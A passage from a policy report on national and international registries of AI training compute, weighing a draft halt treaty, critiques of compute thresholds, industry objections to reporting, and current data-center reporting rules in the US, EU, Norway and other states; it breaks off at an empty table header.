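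Scher's argument will persuade only governments that share his view of the danger. A government that expects to control superintelligence, or doubts that anyone will build it soon, still has reason to race. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

MIRI replies that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after an alarming accident or a surge of public support. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) likewise suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, it makes sense to have a treaty text ready, and also trained officials and a list of data centers, because a crisis would leave little time to prepare them.

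### Limits below current practice

Even governments that liked the idea would find the draft's limits difficult to accept. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's legal maximum, 10²⁴ FLOP, as slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, and give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This comparison understates the gap, because MIRI itself cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times the draft's maximum, and the reporting threshold that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 was a hundred times the maximum.

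Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could have irreversible consequences. Their limit also allows for better algorithms. If the agreement took effect in two years and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. People could keep using existing models in the meantime, and negotiators could choose different numbers.

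These are reasonable answers if the danger is as great as the draft says. A government that puts the risk much lower would mostly see the downsides, which include forgone benefits from better AI and losses for industry and financial markets. The draft acknowledges both, and also acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI.

### National steps before a treaty

A treaty would still depend on national authorities to collect most of the data. Under the draft, each state would have to find the chip clusters on its own territory, using reporting laws, sales records and interviews with people who build data centers. Scher and colleagues call mandatory reporting a foundation for this work. They also assume in their timetable that states will be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, so a country that started from nothing would struggle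 to meet the first deadlines.

For this reason, treaty advocates support many national measures. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking AI chips now, oversee their use through cloud companies, and share the locations of large data centers with other countries that have sizable AI capabilities. They also advise against building covert data centers because these would make a later agreement harder to verify.

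They also describe one way negotiations could develop, which they call a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend. The United States and China would first track their own hardware and make limited declarations. They would then exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers, and notify each other before major training runs. Other countries could join by using the same reporting formats. Negotiations over binding limits would come only after that.

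In this scenario, records come before limits, as they do on the national-first path. The main difference is that the two leading powers would work out the system between themselves and host states would join later, whereas supporters of national reporting hope that host states can begin without those powers. The two camps also expect different things from the early records. Scher and colleagues value them as preparation for limits and would not rely on them to restrain anyone.

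Some national records would be more useful than others as preparation for such a treaty. Reports on runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would describe training that the draft would almost always ban, and would miss every run in the band that it would monitor. A chip inventory would be much more useful, provided it recorded serial numbers and interconnects and covered even small clusters. Norway could require one now. Foreign inspectors would still have to verify the inventory after the treaty took effect, but they would already have a list to work from.

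## The case against a registry of either kind

Norway would want to know whether the information was worth collecting before requiring even a chip inventory. Some researchers think training compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Cloud companies object to the cost of reporting and to exposing their customers. A shared list of data centers could also help spies and attackers. A few of these objections apply to any registry, but most are much stronger against one that is very detailed or that many governments can read.

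### Does compute still track ability?

Sara Hooker, then head of the developer Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, made an early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." She pointed out that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. She attributed much of the recent progress to better data and training methods, and noted that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over another number.

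Her examples compare parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the amount of text. Llama-3 8B would have used as much compute as Falcon 180B if its developer had trained it on 22.5 times as many tokens as Falcon. The comparison therefore shows that size is a poor guide to ability, but it shows less about compute. Her point about better data and methods is stronger, because these directly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

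Nobody knows exactly how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given capability is falling. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three per year, which is at the low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026). The high end is 60. If a worrying model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, developers could train its equal below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over two years at the slow rate, or in under seven months at the fast rate. According to *The Closing Window*, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if the trend continued until a single consumer chip was enough to train such a model.

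A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because developers keep using more compute. In July 2024, Hooker objected that no model in use had yet reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will have passed it by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could easily keep a list of 165 models, but testing them all thoroughly would be a lot of work. Some would no longer be near the frontier, while newer models below the threshold might be more dangerous.

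### Computation outside the main training run

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by using more computation for inference, which means running the model, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. In one test it cites, results kept improving as inference compute grew by a factor of 10,000. However, a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute.

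In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) goes further and says that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. He suggests that a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ with enough inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, so a government can't use them to decide how far to lower its threshold. But he does identify a real gap, because the EU's threshold and the revoked American one both ignore inference.

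The evidence on how much computing has moved to inference is mixed. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency sees a decisive shift in energy use from training to inference. McKinsey projected that inference would overtake training in 2027, while the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear.

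Such a shift would most affect records of training runs. They would have no entry if the Californian developer used its sixty days in Norway to run a finished model, while the chip inventory and the customer file would be as complete as before. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor the attempts at a task that score well, creates a related problem. Heim and Koessler count only the main run, partly because in 2024 later training usually added about 1 percent to total training compute. The largest share they knew of for a major model was about 14 percent. If reinforcement learning takes up much more than that, their method will miss a large part of the compute. Regulators can fix this by counting all the training, as the EU does.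 It is harder to fix the problem that a small addition to the total can hide a large gain in ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose they give a threshold. They would use it only to select models for testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards a developer needs.

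Hooker would adjust the threshold each year based on the models that developers release, and combine compute with several measures of performance. Officials can't measure a model's performance before it exists. They could set a moving threshold, but they would need compute figures from developers, and a registry is one way to get them. Her argument therefore weakens the case for fixed thresholds much more than the case for keeping records.

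Supporters of thresholds also accept that thresholds will become less effective. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that better hardware and software will weaken many compute-based measures over time, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to revise thresholds and add other criteria. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen.

The reply works well for a registry that helps officials decide what to examine, where a mistake might mean a wasted test or a model they have to find another way. It works much less well for a treaty that bans runs above a certain size, because a threshold that is too high makes a dangerous run legal and one that is too low forbids useful work. Better algorithms are therefore a bigger problem for the treaty-first path.

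### What reporting would cost companies

In 2024, cloud companies and trade associations commented on two rules proposed by the US Commerce Department: a know-your-customer rule for cloud operators and a reporting rule for American developers and owners of large computing clusters.

The department estimated that each KYC check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies such as web hosts and cloud providers, replied that banks spend $500 to $4,500 on each review. One member thought a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a system.

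Much of this cost came from the proposal's breadth, since it was also meant to stop foreign hackers. An operator would have had to check every customer to find out which were foreign, and the coalition feared that the rule would cover even blog-hosting services. A rule limited to large training runs could exempt nearly all these customers. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, the sixty-day run in Norway costs $57.6 million, and even a $4,500 check adds less than 0.01 percent to that.

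A narrow rule still needs a way to exclude ordinary customers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that KYC proposals generally use compute thresholds for this. If developers could train dangerous models on small clusters, operators would have to check far more customers, at greater cost.

The department expected the developer reports to take 5,000 hours of work a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, called this a vast underestimate in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024). The software industry's SIIA agreed in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which said that each report would involve engineers, safety testers, sales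 forecasters and lawyers. None of the three offered its own estimate. If the true figure were ten times the department's, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees, a small expense for a company that can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

All three associations wanted the department to ask for reports less often than every quarter and to protect them better. None asked it to abandon the reports. Their comments are good evidence that the proposal needed revision, but weak evidence that reporting is too expensive to be worthwhile.

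### What operators know and whom they expose

Operators also said that they often don't have the information the KYC proposal called for. BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, wrote in *Comments on Department of Commerce Request for Comments on Proposed Rule* (2024) that operators generally can't see, for example, whether anyone has stolen a customer's model. It added that the US Stored Communications Act appeared to forbid operators from handing over customer records without a subpoena or other legal process.

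BSA suggested that foreign customers using more than 10²⁶ FLOP report to the US government themselves, with operators only checking that they had done so. It also wanted an international framework in which developers would report their compute to their home governments, which would share the information with partners. This is surprisingly close to the national-first path for a proposal from an industry critic of the rule. But it leaves out the host state, so Norway would learn about the Californian developer's run on machines in Norway only if the United States chose to tell it.

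Privacy is a more serious concern once governments share customer records. CCIA's *Comments to Commerce Rule for IaaS Providers* (2024) warned that foreign governments might demand the data, or copy the American rule and use it against dissidents, journalists and human rights workers. The Global Network Initiative's *Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* predicted that large stores of customer data would attract government orders and cyberattacks.

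These are strong reasons not to collect everyone's details. They are much weaker reasons not to record customers who rent thousands of chips, because few journalists rent that many. The companies in such a record would worry about trade secrets instead. A competitor that knew the size and end date of a training run could estimate when a new model would be released and how much its developer had spent on it.

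Amazon Web Services warned that the KYC rule might drive customers to foreign cloud companies (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations said that AI reporting would undermine trust in American providers. They asked the Commerce Department to consider limiting the reporting to customers from "countries of concern." If Norway adopted the same limit, its records would not include the British subsidiary.

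The fear of losing customers is a good argument against one country acting alone, but it is also a reason to adopt common rules, because a customer gains little by leaving an American operator for a Norwegian one that has to ask the same questions.

### A list of targets

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Brookings reports that the strikes also interrupted power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. An attacker doesn't have to destroy the chips, because disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes AI data centers as likely targets for China and Russia, which might want to steal or sabotage the technology.

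Brookings does not discuss registries, but its account raises the worry that a single file listing the location and capacity of every large data center could help attackers. Attackers can already find many of these sites. Brookings describes data centers as "costly to conceal," and Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that the largest draw hundreds of megawatts at "fixed locations with known addresses." Richardson and colleagues compiled their whole dataset of projects from public sources. Satellite images can show a building's size, cooling equipment and power lines, which give a rough idea of its capacity.

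A government with its own satellites would learn very little from a register that listed only addresses and approximate capacity. The register could be more useful to a militant group, which would not have to search for the sites. Keeping the list secret would help against such a group, but less against a foreign intelligence service.

Much less is public about what goes on inside data centers, including the number of chips at each site. Outsiders can't easily tell who is renting the chips or when a training run will end. The end date would be very useful to someone who wanted to steal a new model. Under the KYC proposal, operators would have reported that date and the security measures around the finished model. Combining those reports with a list of addresses would create a file much more dangerous than the addresses alone.

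Norway could reduce the danger by keeping security details out of the registry and sharing only regional totals. SIIA cited recent breaches of government data, asked for an isolated system with strict access controls, and objected to sending reports by email. These precautions would suit a registry that tracked the growth of computing power, but they would be harder to apply in a verification regime because inspectors need exact locations and serial numbers. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would receive all this information, so protection against hackers would not keep it from a potential attacker.

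Customer records can also make a data center safer. An article in Lawfare argues that companies with advanced AI systems should at least know who else is using the building, because a rival might rent space there to get access to their equipment. An operator that checks its customers is more likely to notice this, and it can do these checks without an international registry.

### Would anyone use the records?

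The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's broadest complaint was that nobody had shown identity checks would work. It cited a presidential advisory committee, which concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. CCIA added that hackers could use stolen identities. This evidence applies only partly to AI training. Renting 20,000 chips for two months requires a large, expensive contract, which makes a stolen identity harder to use, although a developer could still conceal its identity by using a shell company.

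Even a confidential national registry would take up officials' time. Hooker notes that governments have a severe shortage of technical staff and wants them to say which risks they are trying to reduce. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, warns that work on thresholds could divert people from harms that AI is already causing. Norway could limit the work by recording only chips, their owners and the largest customers. This registry would stay useful if developers moved from training to inference, and it would expose little if Norway kept it confidential. But Norway would still need a definite use for it, such as planning for a loss of computing power or checking a developer's account of a large run. It would also need someone with the time and skill to do the checking.

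## What governments make data centers report today

Norway already collects a small part of the information that an international registry of AI training runs would hold. Since January 2025, its Electronic Communications Act has required companies that run data centers to register with Nkom, the national communications authority. The requirement starts at half a megawatt of subscribed electrical power, enough for about 400 H100 chips and their servers. Operators must give details of the company and its services, but they do not have to report how many AI chips they hold, who rents them or what anyone trains on them.

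Other host states have similar gaps. Their rules for data-center operators mostly cover electricity and security, and their AI rules mostly apply to developers. The most detailed reporting on chips and customers goes to the United States, which makes such reporting a condition of access to American technology.

### American rules that lapsed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government demand information from industry. The order required developers to report current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report who held the finished model, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found.

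Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. The data center in the Norwegian example would have reached a fifth of that threshold.

The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024 would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The proposal covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. An American company might therefore have had to report a cluster abroad, but only to the US government.

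Some companies reported under the order. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to supply information, and the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey later that year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never adopted the proposed rule.

The KYC proposal for cloud companies rested on two executive orders, and only Biden's has been revoked. That order was the basis for requiring companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. The requirement to identify foreign customers came from an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, to counter foreign hackers. The department has adopted neither requirement, but it could probably revive the customer checks without a new order from the president.

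Even if the department had adopted the rule, it would have produced little information about foreign-owned data centers, because it applied only to American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. The Norwegian operator in the example is neither, so it would have had no duty to identify the British subsidiary or report the sixty-day run.

California has since adopted a law for developers, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law does not require advance notice of a training run or any reports from data-center operators.

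### Reports in exchange for chips

The US government can also collect information through export controls. When a company needs permission to send advanced chips abroad, BIS can require information about the buyer as a condition. It can do this even when the buyer is a foreign company that American AI laws would not cover.

The most complete reports come from a program for trusted foreign data centers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in October 2024 (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). A data center applies for approval once, and American suppliers can then ship to it under a general authorization instead of applying for a license each time (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). As described earlier, the approved operator reports to BIS twice a year on its chips, their use and its customers.

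The host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure. But the operator sends its reports to BIS, and a host government that wanted the same figures would have to obtain them itself.

These reports come closer than any others to covering all three kinds of record, but they can describe how a data center uses its computing power without listing individual training runs. The program also covers only data centers that apply and pass the review. An operator that expects to fail, or has no trouble getting chips, has little reason to apply.

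The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the program's 2024 rules in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, as part of a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally removed most of it in November 2026. The 2024 text is therefore a good guide to how the program was meant to work, but it may not match what an approved data center must file now.

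BIS can also attach reporting conditions to individual licenses. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can be strict, but they differ from license to license and are usually confidential, so other governments can't easily adopt them as a common form.

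### Customer lists from China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened a way for exporters to get licenses to sell certain AI chips to China, and it created an unusual record of customers in the process. The policy covers chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, about a third more than an H100's, and that stay within a limit on memory bandwidth.

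The buyer in China has to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone who will use the chips remotely. The license application must also list remote users that are located in certain countries or have parent companies headquartered there. The US government could therefore receive a partial customer list for a data center inside China.

The list is self-reported and covers only the users the buyer has or expects when it applies. A Chinese company that buys Chinese chips or smuggled American ones files no application. Still, the rule shows how much a seller can ask of a buyer who wants the product badly enough.

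The reference to parent companies closes a simple loophole. Without it, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy chips as a Singaporean customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) clarified that the license requirement covers companies outside China whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS said this requirement had applied since November 2023. However, it covered only buying chips, so a company could get around the controls by renting them.

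### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, US export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached this conclusion in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent from a Malaysian data center the same chips that an exporter would have needed a license to ship to China.

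The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap when it took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

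The threshold applies to both single buildings and linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. For example, 300 H100s at one site have a total TPP of about 4.7 million, well under the limit. Three such sites, linked and serving the same Chinese customer, would have a total of about 14.2 million and exceed it.

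A data center can also come under the rule after its chips arrive, if it starts to provide that much computing power to a Chinese company. Its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get a license. Data centers that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one if they want to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that they may otherwise face export restrictions.

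Operators, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. This check is broader than the test for a license. If a Chinese investor owns 10 percent of a customer headquartered in Singapore, the operator's checks should reveal the investor, but the stake alone would not make the customer's ultimate parent Chinese.

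The rule creates many more customer records than BIS receives, because an operator may learn a great deal from checking who owns its customers but keep most of that information in its own files. BIS sees the information when someone applies for a license, files a report that the rule requires, or responds to an investigation.

### Five countries and a monthly report

The rule's second part now requires a license to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Exporters don't need the license if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and someone files reports.

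Accounts of the rule differ on who must file the reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American-headquartered companies file them monthly. Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to the exporter, reexporter or transferor, meaning whoever sends the chips or passes them on. The difference matters for a registry because an exporter knows what it shipped but not who is using the chips a year later.

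Another exemption covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper. This exemption also depends on reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Those reports could show some of what customers do with their chips, but only for a use that BIS considers harmless.

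Suppose the 20,000 chips in the Norwegian example were in Johor, Malaysia, instead. If a Malaysian company ran the data center, an exporter sending it new chips would need a license. If Amazon ran it, the exporter could ship without a license but would be subject to the reporting condition. Neither procedure would require anyone to report that a Californian developer had begun a sixty-day training run.

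If the customer's ultimate parent were in Shanghai, the data center would be providing about 316 million TPP to a Chinese company, 26 times the threshold, and would then need a license whether it was in Norway or Malaysia. The rule's reach therefore depends more on who rents the chips than on where they are. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and a general picture of the world's computing power would be a by-product.

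Host governments have reason to help enforce the US rule. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face consequences such as import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. Malaysia, where data centers have drawn nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, has told them to comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore's government was still discussing the rule's scope with US officials in November.

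The details may change, since BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity across sites. The interim rule is already binding, so data centers have to check their customers before the final version is issued.

### Europe's separate files

The European Union collects information about large training runs from developers. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the compute used to train a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice is due within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or the developer learning that it will, which can happen before training ends.

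The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. It covers developers outside the EU if they put their models on the European market. The Californian company would therefore have to report its run of about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the Commission if it planned to sell the model in the EU. Norway, which is not an EU member, would not automatically receive a copy of the report.

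The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation must cover the model's design and number of parameters, its training data, the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed. Developers don't specifically have to include the data center's name or location, so an official could have an accurate figure for a training run without knowing which country hosted it.

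The EU separately requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year by May 15, under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 Commission regulation. The reports go into a European database, directly or through a national system. Data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection are exempt.

Operators report the name and location of the data center, who owns and runs it, its floor area, its installed power, and how much energy and water it uses. They also report its capacity for processing and storing data, and the data traffic in and out. The form has no field for the number or type of AI chips, or for the data center's customers.

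These reports could still help officials decide where to look. A data center with 20,000 H100s would need around 25 megawatts for the servers alone, 50 times the reporting threshold, so it would be easy to tell apart from an ordinary office server room. But a large cloud company's data center that stores photographs and runs websites could use as much power. The Commission also keeps the data on individual sites confidential and publishes only combined figures.

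The EU has a shared register of data-center companies, designed for cybersecurity. Under the NIS2 Directive, companies that provide cloud or data-center services give national authorities their name, address, contact details, internet address ranges and a list of the member states where they operate. National authorities forward all of this except the internet address ranges to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The register shows that governments can pool national filings on data centers, at least when the filings contain information that companies have little reason to hide.

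The EU keeps separate records on AI models, data centers' electricity use and companies. The model and electricity records share no reference number that would link a model to a building. If a developer trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in an Irish data center, the Commission could have both the developer's notice and the operator's energy report but be unable to tell that they covered the same training run.

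### South Korea and Malaysia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's rules, it puts its duties on AI companies and uses training compute to decide which systems need extra attention. Its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds other conditions, so a system above the threshold is not automatically covered.

Companies with covered systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies need a representative in South Korea. The results describe how a company manages risk, which is more useful for judging safety than a FLOP figure alone. The ministry does not receive a customer list or a chip inventory from the data center where the training took place.

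Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or ship them through the country to another destination. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

The permits record only chips that leave the country. A company that imports 20,000 chips and installs them in Johor doesn't need a permit, and it is unlikely to apply for one if it later smuggles the chips out. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips brought in by a company called Speedmatrix had later left the country lawfully. With an inventory of chips in the country, officials could have started by comparing the company's entry with the chips on site.

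### Australia, Japan, Britain and Canada

Australia keeps records of data centers, but none are designed to track AI training. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires companies responsible for certain data storage and processing facilities to give information to a confidential government register. These are mainly facilities that serve governments or other critical infrastructure. The register covers where the facilities are, how they operate, and who owns or can influence them, including investors with a stake of 10 percent or more. Because it tracks ownership and influence over the facility itself, a foreign company would not appear just for renting all of the facility's chips.

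Australia's national system for energy and greenhouse gas reporting may also require large data centers to report their energy use each year. It covers any facility that uses at least 100 terajoules a year, an average of about 3.2 megawatts. As in Europe, the reports can identify a large site but don't show what it computes.

The Australian government has set out expectations for new data centers that cover the national interest, energy, water, jobs and local research, but these are not legal reporting duties. It also has plans for developers of frontier models, but these plans don't create any records. A rule for developers would leave the same gap as the EU's rule does unless it also required them to name the data centers they used.

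Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, lets the government investigate problems and advise companies. It relies on cooperation, has no penalties and sets no compute threshold for reporting. Data-center operators that use a lot of energy report their energy use every year under an older law. The government also learns about some AI chips through subsidies, because cloud companies that apply for them under Japan's economic security law must submit their investment plans. Companies that buy chips without subsidies don't have to submit these plans.

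Britain has relied on voluntary agreements under which leading developers let its AI Security Institute test their models. For data centers, the main proposal has been the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it would regulate data centers of at least one megawatt, or at least ten if a company runs the data center only for its own use. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents. This could give regulators a good list of sites, but the bill is meant to keep services running and does not require operators to report what their customers train.

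Canada's proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. It would have regulated certain AI systems according to their likely effects, but it would not have required data centers to report their chips or customers.

### Who holds which records

The table compares the information governments receive under these rules. A "no" means the rule does not call for regular reports of that kind of record, though officials may still be able to demand it in an investigation.

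| Rule and status | Who reports, and to whom | Training runs | Customers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and 2024 proposal (revoked; never adopted) | Developers and cluster owners, to the US | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | No | Location and capacity of very large clusters |
| US KYC proposal (never adopted) | American cloud companies, to the US | Foreign customers' large runs | Operators identify foreign customers | Type used in a reported run |
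| US program for approved data centers (2024 version; later amended) | Approved operators abroad, to the US | General use only | Yes | Yes, twice a year |
| US rule on chip sales to China (January 2026) | License applicants, to the US | No | Some remote users | Chips in the application |
| US remote-access rule (in force November 2026) | Exporters and, for some licenses, operators, to the US | No | Operators check ownership; BIS sees some results | Some shipments |
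| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers, to the Commission | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No |
| EU energy database (in force) | Operators, to the Commission, directly or through member states | No | No | Power and general server capacity |
| EU cybersecurity register (in force) | Cloud and data-center companies, to member states and ENISA | No | No | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | AI companies, to the science ministry | Risk management for some systems above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No |
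| Malaysia's chip permits (in force) | Exporters and shippers, to the trade ministry | No | No | Chips leaving or passing through |
| Australia's infrastructure register (in force) | Certain operators, to the government | No | No; owners of the facility only | No |
| Norway's data-center register (in force) | Operators, to Nkom | No | No | No |

None of these host states collects all three kinds of record from operators, and neither do Japan, Britain or Canada. None of them collects even a general inventory of AI chips. The EU comes closest to collecting records of training runs, but it gets this information from developers rather than data-center operators.

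The US program for approved data centers shows that operators can supply most of this information in one report. A host state could require the same report from every large data center on its territory, including those that don't seek US approval.

The US government knows more than the host government about some data centers. An approved operator reports its chips and customers to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), while the host's rules may require it to report only electricity use. In Malaysia, license applications and reports on exempt shipments should give BIS a growing record of new American chips entering the country. Malaysia's permits would record those chips only if they left the country. Neither system automatically covers chips that were already in Malaysia and stayed there.

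By contrast, exporters don't ordinarily need a license to send advanced chips to Norway, and the November rule would not require one for the British subsidiary's contract because the subsidiary has an American parent. BIS would receive no regular report on the 20,000 chips, though Nkom would have the operator on its register. US officials might learn more by questioning the exporter or the developer, but they would first need a reason to ask.

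American records also contain little about training. Biden's order required reports on large training runs and clusters in the United States, but it was revoked. The export rules do not replace those reports, because the rules apply to chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. BIS could hold a detailed customer list for an approved data center overseas but have no comparable report on an American company training a model in Texas.

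A host government can't count on seeing the information BIS has, because American law generally keeps export license information confidential unless officials decide that releasing it is in the national interest. Data center operators are in a better position to share their own figures, so a host government could start by requiring that any data center reporting its chips or customers to the US government send the same information to the host country's regulator on the same day.

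## Whether national records could be joined

If several host countries took that step, their regulators would hold the same chip and customer figures that data centers send to Washington. Combining the records would still require a common unit and threshold, shared identifiers for companies, sites, chips and runs, matching reporting dates, and a legal right to send the data abroad. Converting the units is mostly arithmetic. Shared identifiers are harder because officials would have to agree on them, and the legal right may require new legislation in some of the countries.

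### Converting the thresholds

Rules on AI computing set their thresholds in total operations for a training run, in operations per second or TPP for chips, and in megawatts for a building. The two chip measures are easy to convert into each other. When a chip can work at several bit lengths, the US rules use whichever gives the highest TPP, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), and they ignore the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, which can be checked against the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule set a quota of 790 million TPP for many countries, which the law firm Perkins Coie equated to roughly 50,000 high-end chips in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Dividing the quota by the H100's TPP gives about 49,900 chips.

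The remote-access rule's threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. To compare it with a threshold for training runs, an official also has to assume how long the chips run and at what utilization. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. They would need 386 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese developer could therefore remotely use a data center's chips at just under the American threshold for a whole year without reaching the European one.

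The table uses the same assumptions for other thresholds. Two of these thresholds come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements.

| Capacity threshold | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
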